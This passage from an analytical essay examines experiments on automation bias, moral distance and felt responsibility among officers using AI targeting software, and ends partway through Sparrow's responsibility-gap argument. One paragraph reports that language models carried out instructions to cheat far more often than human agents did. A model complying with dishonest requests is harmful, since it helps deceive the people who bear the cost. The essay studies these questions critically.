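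These participants plainly gave the robot more weight than it deserved, but it is less clear that they were unreasonable. They never learned whether any answer was right. The robot said it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred from its frequent disagreement that it was faulty. But six disagreements in 12 trials is weak evidence, since even a robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the laboratory participants about four times. Those who changed their minds had also been less sure to begin with. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 66 for those who did not. Someone who has nearly forgotten the symbol may think she has little to lose by trusting a partner that seems competent.

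Under Jovchevski and colleagues' narrower definition, it is doubtful that this was automation bias. The marked image had disappeared, so participants could check the robot's answer only against their own memory. The experiment is good evidence that people will defer to a bad machine when they are unsure and cannot verify its advice. It is much weaker evidence about an officer who can open the report about the family with one click.

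Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to reverse their decision when the robot disagreed than those who had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to harm people may therefore be less persuasive than bad advice to spare them. If that holds for officers, the overall reversal rate will exaggerate the number of wrongful approvals, so investigators should count reversals towards harming and towards sparing separately. The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence by about 16 points, although its advice was worthless. A test that scored only the final answers would miss this increase, which matters because a falsely reassured officer may stop looking for reasons to refuse.

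The participants were undergraduates in the laboratory and American adults online. The researchers acknowledge that the task did not resemble real target identification. Officers have training, intelligence files and usually colleagues, any of which might make them harder to sway. The lack of feedback is another limitation, though officers may not get any either.

### Whether the adviser has to be a machine

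Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their participants might have deferred just as much to a person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both kinds of adviser. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that this was still under way, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

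People switched most often on the advice of a well-trained human. When the adviser was still in training, they switched more often on the algorithm's advice than on the human's. Horowitz and Kahn think people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as better than an analyst prone to human error. Deference therefore seems to depend on how competent people believe the adviser to be, not only on whether it is a machine.

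However, their main measure was how often people switched answers, and it counts a switch from wrong to right the same as the reverse, so it measures reliance rather than bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two when they gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. On the easier images, which showed enough of the aircraft for people to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

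Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably too high. If it were right, under-trust would be a far bigger problem than over-trust. They say they analysed only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy images each, and AI advice on about 44% of them, would have had about 519 trials with advice, whether or not the AI contradicted them. The analysis contains 516 trials, so it seems to include many in which the cadet was right from the start, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

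The cadets' lower rate of commission errors is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it but say they cannot prove this. The cadets were right in 77% of their practice rounds, while the public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their own answer when the machine disagrees. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They could not adjust for the date, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI and its mistakes much more familiar.

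The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when the adviser was still in training. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. This is roughly how a sensible person should respond if she knows nothing else about her adviser.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were students who had not yet become officers. The earlier military research they cite, by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, dealt mainly with attitudes towards AI. They recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- or late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to bias. Until then, claims about how readily serving officers defer to targeting software rest on evidence from people who are not serving officers.

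### Moral advice after three months together

Identifying an aircraft is a question of fact. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested whether advice could also change a moral judgment. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on command-and-control exercises as part of a course, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Both kinds of adviser did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. The five options ran from sacrificing all the soldiers and saving all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to the reverse, with about four million.

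Each cadet chose an option and then received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimize total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets then changed their answer, including 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (48.8%) and 10 of the 21 with a human one (47.6%). The adviser next recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first choice. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first one, and only one cadet moved the other way.

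The near-identical rates suggest that deference need not be specific to machines. However, the groups were so small that the results are compatible with a true difference of roughly 25 percentage points in either direction. If officers do defer equally to people and software, they may accept mistakes just as readily after a commander replaces the software with a human analyst. To test whether the machine is the problem, investigators should give some officers the same wrong advice from a colleague.

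It is also hard to say how many cadets were biased rather than persuaded. Minimizing total deaths and protecting civilians are both serious moral reasons, so a cadet may have changed her mind because she considered a reason she had earlier neglected. The recommendation has no known error rate, which makes it hard to judge how much weight it deserved. In their written explanations, cadets mostly gave moral reasons, and at most 8% indicated that they were just following the adviser. One cadet with a robot adviser wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". However, people do not always know what influenced them. There was also no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds merely because someone asked them twice.

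The study cannot show whether three months of working with a machine caused moral deskilling in the cadets, because Tossell and colleagues first measured moral judgment when the three months were over. Nobody knows how the cadets would have answered at the start. Comparing the robot group with the human group does not solve the problem, because both had an adviser to rely on, and any skill lost through having help could have declined equally in both.

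### The Patriot incidents

During the Iraq War in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot system had classified friendly aircraft as threats. The shootdowns are among the best-known military examples of automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses air defence incidents involving the US Army and Navy as one of its three case studies.

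Writers disagree about what went wrong between the operators and the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators acted on the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. That would be strong automation bias, since they followed the machine despite evidence against it. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks excessive trust was probably the cause, but has in mind people in fast and confusing situations who feel they must trust the system. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

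These accounts lead to different remedies. Training operators to doubt the system might help if they had time to use the evidence but ignored it. It would do little for operators who had only seconds, who would need a slower procedure or a better way to identify friendly aircraft. If the organization had taught its crews to leave the system on its automated settings, an operator who did so was following a bad rule, and someone higher up gave the machine too much weight.

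The before-and-after test cannot show whether the system's classification swayed the operators, because nobody recorded what they would have decided without it. Investigators can still ask what contradictory information was on the screens, how long the operators had and what their orders were. They could also replay the radar tracks to other crews in a simulator, showing the classification to only some of them. If both groups fired equally often, the classification probably was not what led the crews to fire.

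A crew can also make a fatal mistake by rejecting what its system shows. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. Trusting the system less would have been the wrong lesson for this crew, though someone who had read only about the Patriot incidents might recommend it to all operators.

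### Whether bias grows with exposure

If automation bias appears at once and then grows over months of use, an investigator could easily mistake it for a loss of skill.

The evidence on this is mixed, partly because "exposure" can mean job experience, general familiarity with AI or time spent with one system. Job experience does not reliably protect people. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it. In another study, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

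People with middling familiarity with AI seem to be the most easily swayed by its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored their participants on what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They explain this by the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. But they did not follow people over time as they learned more, so those who seek out knowledge of AI may have been more careful to begin with. Horowitz (2026) suggests, in a discussion of nuclear stability, that automation bias may become less likely as knowledge and experience of AI increase. That is plausible, but an officer can spend years approving nominations without learning much about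 how the software works.

Of the three kinds of exposure, time with one system is the most relevant to a targeting unit and the least studied in the military research above. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who see an algorithm make mistakes often start to reject its advice, even when it outperforms them. Bias may therefore depend less on how long people use a system than on whether they find out about its errors. If so, it would tend to grow among officers who never learn what happened after they approved a strike.

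Investigators could repeat the before-and-after test with the same officers when they join the unit, after six months and after two years, using new files of similar difficulty and the same share of wrong recommendations each time. The officers' first answers would show how well they judge before seeing the advice, and their second answers would show how far they defer to it. If the first answers stay just as good while the officers accept more wrong recommendations, their bias is growing but their skill is intact. Investigators would need a separate removal test to find out whether the officers would still be biased after the unit withdrew the software.

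If the first answers get worse, the officers may be losing skill, or they may be trying less hard because they know help is coming. Deferring more to the software would then be partly justified. An officer who is right 70% of the time should not routinely defer to software that is right 60% of the time, but she should if her own accuracy falls to 55%. An investigator who counted only how often she followed the software would conclude that her automation bias had increased, when her judgment had declined and she was right to defer more.

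## Checking whether distance weakened restraint

To find out whether distance has weakened an officer's restraint, investigators have to change the distance and nothing else. This is difficult, partly because "distance" can mean three different things.

### Three kinds of distance

An officer may be physically remote, across town or on another continent. She may know a family only as data, such as a row that reads "5 occupants, 3 under 12". Or a machine may carry out the act, so that she approves a list or sets a goal and never releases a weapon herself. These kinds of distance often occur together, but they don't have to. A drone pilot is remote but may watch the same people on camera for days. A soldier who lays a mine is physically present at the place where it will kill someone, but the device does the killing.

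| Kind of distance | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Physical remoteness | Where the officer sits, or where she believes the target is | The file, the images, the time available and her own safety |
| People seen only as data | A row of figures, or the same facts with names and faces | Every fact that bears on whether the strike is permissible |
| A machine carries out the act | Whether she, a colleague or a machine releases the weapon | The weapon's accuracy and the expected deaths |

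Most everyday comparisons don't keep these things the same. If drone pilots kill fewer civilians than infantry do, that may be because the pilots are safe and usually have longer to look. If officers refuse more strikes once they have live video, they may have seen something the table left out, such as a child's bicycle in the yard. That is a good reason to give them video, but it doesn't show that they cared too little before. An officer who hesitates to let an autonomous weapon attack may simply doubt that it will hit the right house.

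Even identical information may have less effect through a screen. *Socializing While Alone*, a research review, concludes that people communicating by computer are less engaged, process less information and have weaker inhibitions than when they communicate face to face. Investigators should therefore ask officers afterwards what they remember of each file. If those who saw the row forgot the three children, inattention may explain their approvals. If they remember the children and still approve more often than officers who saw faces, weakened concern is the better explanation.

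### Remoteness and ladybugs

In 2017 the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues published what they called the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 university students watched an assistant demonstrate a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs, which many people find cute or lucky. Each student then received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill them all. Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others saw and heard it by video from another room. The researchers told half of the video group that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

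Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer insects than those who used video. Among the video group, believing that the machine was across the country made no significant difference.

The comparison within the video group is the cleaner test of physical remoteness, because both halves had the same view and differed only in where they thought the machine was. The comparison between the room and the video changed more than distance, because it also put a screen between the students and the insects. Rutchick and his colleagues conclude that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. That seems right, although a non-significant difference between the two halves can't rule out a modest effect of physical distance. Pacific Standard gives the direction of the main result but not its size, which an investigator would need to know how many officers a similar test requires.

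This experiment is hard to apply to targeting because insects are not people and, more importantly, because the students could not make a wrongful choice in the sense that an officer can. No ladybug deserved to live more than another. An officer who approves more strikes from far away might be approving wrongful ones, or she might have become less reluctant to approve justified ones. To distinguish between these, a military version of the experiment would need files for both justified and wrongful strikes.

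### Letting a machine do it

To study what happens when people hand an act to a machine, researchers have used cheating for money instead of violence. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 people ten die rolls each and paid them one cent for every point reported, so reporting a six every time earned 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves, while the other groups had to instruct a simple program to report them.

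| How people reported the rolls | Entirely honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without telling the machine to lie.

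The 15% figure probably exaggerates how dishonest people wanted to be. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Others may have seen a middle setting as a fair compromise. The findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, but any setting beyond the accuracy end would raise those numbers too. The drop from 95% to 75% is smaller but harder to explain in these ways, because those participants had to spell out each false report.

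It is also doubtful that the machine itself made people less honest. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, there was no clear evidence that they asked the machines to cheat more. In another version, participants decided how much income to declare for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% and people 85.0%, a small but real difference. How vaguely a person can give an instruction seems to matter more than who receives it. An investigator should therefore look at what officers enter into a system. An officer who sets a goal such as "maximize targets destroyed" can more easily avoid thinking about whom she is asking the system to kill than one who approves each address.

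Language models complied with dishonest requests much more often than people did. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models, including older ones such as GPT-4, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. A unit that replaces a subordinate with a machine may likewise lose someone who would have refused, so wrongful strikes could increase even if officers care no less about the victims.

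In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% used ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced the AI and followed the same steps.

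Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who wanted its help may have already decided to keep more of the money. However, generally generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish ones, so the result was not just due to selfish people choosing the AI. Randomly assigning people to use it would help settle the question. Participants who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, which suggests felt diffusion of responsibility at least as much as moral distance. People in a chain of command may feel less responsible for what they do even without a machine.

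Delegation can also make people more generous. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this from a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment in which people who chose human agents to give money away tended to pick those who would give least. These results suggest that delegating a decision doesn't always weaken restraint, and that delegating to a person can weaken it too.

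### How far money can stand in for killing

These experiments involve small sums and personal profit, and in the die-roll task only the researchers lost money. An officer usually gains nothing personally from a strike and may believe that it will save lives, so if she approves too readily, greed is unlikely to be the reason.

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* suggests when the results might carry over. It defines dehumanization as seeing victims as less than fully human. In experiments with written scenarios, dehumanizing language made people more willing to harm strangers for money, but not more willing to harm them for behaving immorally. In surveys, people who thought victims had less capacity for thought and feeling were more likely to support drone strikes that cause civilian casualties, but no more likely to support strikes that kill terrorists.

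If officers are similar, seeing people only as data should matter most for bystanders, such as the family in the house, and less for an enemy commander whom the officer thinks deserves to die. A test that used only files about combatants could therefore miss the problem. The survey results are weaker evidence than the experiments because people who already accept civilian deaths may play down the victims' feelings to justify their view. In *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, Webber (2014) similarly questions whether earlier research had established that dehumanization causes violence.

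Treating someone as a row in a table is also a milder form of dehumanization than calling them vermin, because it leaves out their humanity without denying it. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, single out the open form for its effect on support for violence between groups. Investigators who find open contempt in a unit's messages should therefore not assume that the display caused it.

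### What drone crews report

Drone crews are a natural test of whether distance makes people indifferent, because they kill from thousands of kilometres away but watch their targets closely. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes a former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada who said of the fighting, "it's 18 inches away", referring to the distance to the screen.

The same article cites Jean Otto and Bryant Webber's research, which found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft in diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It also mentions other studies that found more symptoms among drone crews. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of PTSD in drone operators, reports that 8.2% of US Army operators in one large study developed PTSD within 24 months. The review gives no confidence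 interval for this figure and describes the prevalence data as heterogeneous.

Researchers use the term moral injury for lasting damage to someone's conscience after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. It is not the same as PTSD, so the 8.2% is not a rate of moral injury. Rates of moral injury can also be misread. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 participants (26%) had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, and eight of them scored above the cut-off for moral injury. The reported prevalence of 1.6% is the share of those 504, and the share of all participants would be about 0.4%.

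Many people also fail to answer such surveys. *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* reports that 428 of the 989 British veterans contacted, all of whom had sought treatment, completed the questionnaire. Those who answered were on average 50.5 years old, and those who did not were 44.3. *Moral Distress, Mental Health, and Risk and Resilience Factors Among Military Personnel* surveyed Canadian personnel who had worked in care homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports response rates of 19% to 42%, depending on the round, which it calls typical. Neither survey was about drone crews, but a survey of crews could easily have the same problem. If 40% of a unit answered and a tenth of them reported moral injury, the true rate for the unit could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on how many of those who didn't answer also had moral injury.

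Despite these problems, the reports of distress count against the idea that remoteness alone removes concern. Someone who felt nothing for the people on her screen would be unlikely to feel guilty about killing them. But some diagnoses may reflect other strains of the job. Distress after a strike also doesn't show that a pilot was restrained before it, since she may grieve for someone she was too quick to kill.

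Generalizing from crews to officers who see only data is risky. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source who said that people hunted by drones were "just a 'selector' to an analyst". They place the dehumanization in the US drone programme mainly at the level of policy, not among those who carried out the strikes. This fits the ladybug experiment, in which the screen seemed to matter more than physical distance. An officer who approves entries in a table is closer to the analyst's position than to the pilot's.

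### Whether teaming brings people closer

*Conscientious Centaurs* goes further and suggests that working with autonomous weapons might increase people's moral exposure, meaning their risk of feeling guilt or suffering moral injury. It describes moral "enmeshment", in which operators come to see themselves and the machine as a single team and feel responsible for what the machine does.

The article gives three main reasons for expecting this. First, the philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool form a joint agent when they act together, much as marines learn to regard their rifles as part of themselves. Second, bomb-disposal soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, occasionally risked their own safety to protect them, and held something like funerals for destroyed ones. Third, people can feel responsible for things they did not control. In Bernard Williams's example,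 a truck driver kills a child through no fault of his own, and most of us would think something was wrong with him if he felt no regret.

This makes enmeshment plausible but not established, and the article presents its argument as theoretical. The bomb-disposal soldiers cared about their robots, which is different from caring about people whom a robot might kill. An operator could grow fond of her weapon and think even less about its victims. Williams's driver knows he has killed a child, while an operator who never hears of a mistaken strike has nothing in particular to regret. Enmeshment may therefore depend on whether operators learn what happened. Researchers could test for enmeshment by giving operators in a simulation the same news of a mistaken death, but telling some that they had fired and others that the machine had. They could then compare how guilty the operators felt and how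 cautious they were next time.

A survey that finds no moral injury among officers could mean that they have done nothing regrettable, or that they no longer feel regret when they should. *A Taste of Armageddon*, by Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, treats moral injury and moral deskilling as opposite risks to a soldier's character. Autonomous weapons might reduce moral injury by sparing soldiers from killing, but they might also make it harder for soldiers to cultivate military virtue.

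### Cold violence and hot violence

Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing devalues both its targets and the people who carry it out. A system sorts people into categories by a few characteristics and ignores differences that might show someone is innocent. The people operating it concentrate on their own tasks and have fewer occasions to ask whether the killing is right. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify this process. They draw on colonial wars, the Nazi camps and the American use of body counts in Vietnam, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

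Their history is good evidence that people can commit atrocities without rage. It is weaker evidence about distance, because many of the soldiers who treated Vietnamese villagers as enemies were close enough to see their faces. The soldiers' commanders also rewarded high body counts. Vietnam suggests that thinking of people as categories can weaken restraint even at close range, and that removing a screen would not necessarily restore it.

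The usual reply is that distance also removes fear and anger. Renic and Schwarz quote Arkin's view that robots need not have emotions that "cloud their judgment", and Biggar makes a similar point about remote pilots. Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes many atrocities but think this argument leaves out atrocities committed without passion.

Both sides could be right about different strikes. Distance may remove both the fear that makes someone fire too soon and the pity that makes her hold fire. Which effect is larger probably depends on why a unit makes mistakes. In an exercise, investigators could have nearby and remote officers judge equivalent files on an ordinary day and again after news of an attack on their colleagues. If the remote officers approved more wrongful strikes than the nearby officers on the ordinary day but fewer after the news, distance would be weakening both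 pity and anger.

### Whether restraint returns

If distance has only an immediate effect, restraint should return when officers can see the people at risk. Investigators could have the same officers judge files as rows of figures, then equivalent files with names and faces, then rows again. If officers refuse more wrongful strikes when they see names and faces, and fewer when they go back to rows, the effect is immediate. If refusals stay high in the last round, seeing the faces has probably reminded officers of something they now look for in the rows.

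If seeing faces leads newcomers to approve fewer wrongful strikes but makes no difference to long-serving officers, the effect of distance may have become a habit. However, officers who cared more may have left the unit, so it would be better to follow the same people from the time they join. Drone crews could also seem more hardened than any individual has become because distressed colleagues have left.

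None of the experiments above tested whether restraint returned after the distance was gone. Jarrett (2012) describes a study by Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff of whether killing escalates. In it, 50 students each had 12 seconds to feed up to 21 woodlice into a fake extermination machine. A session that short can show whether killing makes further killing easier at the time, but not whether restraint is still low months later.

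Evidence from real wars is mixed. Renic and Schwarz say that American targeting standards deteriorated as drone killing became routine, and quote Barack Obama's remark that the machinery "started becoming too easy". But that is a change in policy, which could have had causes other than individuals becoming hardened. By contrast, *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that troops who kill from far away often feel detached at the time and may come to terms with the killing only long after their service. If he is right, some of their concern survived but came too late to protect anyone.

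An officer who shows little restraint even when she can see people's faces could also have lost moral skill. To tell the difference, investigators can ask her to list the reasons against each strike before she decides. If she mentions children near the target at once but approves the strike anyway, she may be giving their lives too little weight. If she mentions them only after someone points them out, and then refuses the strike, she probably still cares about them, and the problem is more likely her ability to notice them.

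## Checking who felt responsible and who can be held responsible

An officer who notices the children in a target file, cares about them and approves the strike anyway may believe the decision is not really hers, because the software nominated the house, analysts supplied the data and her commander wants results. Investigators can find out how responsible she felt by asking her, and by watching what she does when she decides alone. Separately, to judge whether it would be fair to blame her for the deaths, they need to know what her orders were, what she could see and how long she had.

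### Feeling responsible and deserving blame

Oimann and Salatino (2025) point out in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* that moral philosophers ask whom we can rightly hold responsible for a harm, while psychologists ask how much outsiders blame the people involved and how responsible those people feel. These questions can have different answers for the same strike.

Suppose a strike needs the approval of three officers, so any one of them can stop it. All three read the report about the family and approve, each feeling about a third as responsible as she would have felt alone. There is no responsibility gap, because each could have prevented the deaths and chose not to. All three can be fully to blame, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide among themselves.

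Suppose an officer decides alone, checks everything she can and approves a strike on a building that every source describes as empty. A family moved in an hour earlier, and nobody could have known. She may feel responsible for years, but it would be unfair to blame her or anyone else. This is a responsibility gap by the definition used here, although software had nothing to do with it. War produces many such accidents, so an investigator who finds a gap still has to show that a machine helped create it.

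### How researchers measure the feeling

The simplest way to find out how responsible people feel is to ask them to rate it. But people like to look good, and tend to claim credit for good results and disown bad ones. Psychologists therefore also measure the sense of agency, which is the feeling of having caused an action and its consequences.

In the usual method, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they moved voluntarily than when something else, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, made their finger move. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In one earlier experiment by the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and others, estimates averaged 367 milliseconds when people chose freely and 426 when they followed orders.

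This measure is harder to fake than a rating, but it is further from what an investigator wants to know. An officer can feel strongly that she pressed the button and still think the person who gave the order is responsible.

### Orders and military training

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) had volunteers work in pairs. One could earn money by giving the other a real, painful electric shock. Sometimes the volunteer chose whether to give the shock, and sometimes an experimenter told the volunteer what to do. The first experiment compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The second compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of officer training.

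| Group | Delay estimate when choosing freely | Delay estimate under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | −0.168 | 0.106 |
| Junior cadets (first experiment) | −0.026 | No significant difference |
| Senior cadets | −0.127 | 0.087 |
| Privates | −0.010 | No significant difference |

The estimates are standardized, and lower numbers mean a stronger sense of agency. Civilians and senior cadets felt more agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders. Junior cadets and privates showed no clear difference between the two. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people who regularly follow orders come to experience their own free choices much as they experience obeying orders, and that officer training may reverse this.

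The figures support the first part of that claim less well than they seem to, because the researchers standardized the estimates by subtracting each person's own average. A cadet who gives similar estimates in both conditions therefore scores close to zero in both, whether his sense of agency is weak or strong throughout. Military life had also probably not changed the junior cadets much, since the researchers tested those in the first experiment at the very start of their training.

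The evidence for officer training is mixed too. When choosing freely, senior cadets had a significantly stronger sense of agency than privates, but not significantly stronger than that of junior cadets. The brain's response to the tone, which the researchers did not standardize in this way, is a better sign. Under orders, it was stronger in senior cadets (−10.7 microvolts) than in junior cadets (−7.7) or privates (−6.9), where more negative means stronger. However, the experiment compared different people at one point in time, so the researchers call their suggestions about training tentative.

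The study matters for a targeting unit mainly because it affects which baseline investigators should use. If officers who use targeting software have a weaker sense of agency than civilians do, the military hierarchy may be the cause rather than the software. Investigators would need to compare them with officers of the same rank who work without the software.

### Giving orders to a robot

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, found no sign of the drop in responsibility that many people expect commanders to feel when a machine does the killing. Their volunteers told either a person or a simple robot to press a button that shocked a victim, and earned five cents for each shock. In a third condition, they passed on the experimenter's orders to a person. Forty people took part in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

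| Role | Felt responsibility, first experiment | Felt responsibility, second experiment | Shocks ordered in 60 trials, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 82% | 86% | 22.6 |
| Commanding a person | 81% | 76% | 22.5 |
| Passing on orders to a person | 56% | 56% | 27.5 (the experimenter asked for 30) |

People felt at least as responsible when they commanded a robot as when they commanded a person. They felt clearly more responsible with the robot only in the second experiment, where their brains also responded more strongly to the victim's shock. A robot that presses a button on command probably seems more like a tool than like a person who can share the blame for carrying out an order.

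The large drop was among the intermediaries, who passed on someone else's order. This matters for targeting because the software usually proposes a strike before the officer decides. An officer who works through a list of nominations is formally a commander, because she is allowed to refuse them. But if she experiences each nomination as an instruction to pass along, she may feel more like the intermediaries.

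Delay estimates did not differ between the three roles, even though the ratings did. The two methods may measure different things, or the delay estimates may have been less sensitive here. The researchers had to drop the estimates of 20 of the 48 participants, 14 of whom had ordered shocks on nearly all or nearly none of the trials in at least one condition. Participants also estimated the delay from their own key press, so the delay included the time the person or robot took to act.

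### Advice from an AI

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports a Belgian team's pilot study of software that helps operators decide whether to attack. In the study, 31 military cadets played drone operators. Each saw a radar-like grid that, on some trials, showed an enemy with groups of allied troops around it. Sparing the enemy would lead to five allied deaths, while attacking might kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability that depended on how close they were to the enemy.

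The cadets rated how responsible they felt after using each of three levels of help, on a scale from −100 to 100. With only a basic visual aid, the average was 84. It fell to 72 when the system also displayed the risk to allies, and to 59 when the system recommended whether to attack. Even at 59, the cadets felt mostly responsible. The averages of 72 and 59 did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether a recommendation lowers felt responsibility more than a risk display does.

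Feeling less responsible did not visibly harm the cadets' decisions. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses in 94% of trials with the basic aid, 93% with the risk display and 96% with the recommendation. But the system's recommendations were designed to minimize allied losses, so a cadet who simply accepted them would have done well. The cadets may also have been right to feel less responsible, since the system had done some of the work. The task put only soldiers at risk, though, and people might feel differently about civilians.

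The team's next experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), used one AI that favoured attacking and one that favoured restraint. The advice influenced what cadets did in the morally difficult cases, and they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. Both experiments also used cadets' delay estimates to measure their sense of agency. In the pilot, the estimates indicated a weaker sense of agency in the difficult cases than in the easy ones, but in the 2025 experiment they indicated a stronger one. Investigators should therefore be wary of drawing conclusions about a unit from delay estimates alone.

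A third experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, included serving officers as well as cadets, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Help from the AI made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect. Participants felt less responsible when working with the AI, but they seem to have adjusted this feeling when the AI made mistakes. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues, describes a similar task that allowed 15 seconds in the low-pressure condition and four in the high-pressure condition. Fifteen seconds would put an officer reading a real target file under much more pressure than it put participants in this task.

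None of these experiments shows that people decided badly because they felt less responsible. The AI's advice could have changed both their decisions and their ratings of responsibility. To test whether feeling less responsible leads to worse decisions, investigators could give two groups of officers the same files and the same advice. They would tell one group that each officer's name alone will appear on her approvals, and the other that two colleagues' names will appear as well. The colleagues must have no power to stop a strike, because an officer who expects someone to catch her mistakes has a sensible reason to check less carefully. If the second group feels less responsible and approves more wrongful strikes, the felt diffusion of responsibility is the likely cause.

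### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

No rating can tell investigators whether there was someone they could fairly blame. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines a machine that chooses its own targets and commits what would normally be a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To fight justly, an army must be able to hold someone responsible when its forces kill unlawfully.
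2. It would be unfair to blame the programmers, because they built the machine to make choices that they could not predict or control, and may have warned the army about this.
3. It would be unfair to blame the commander, because he ordered the machine into battle but did not choose whom it attacked and could not control that choice.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
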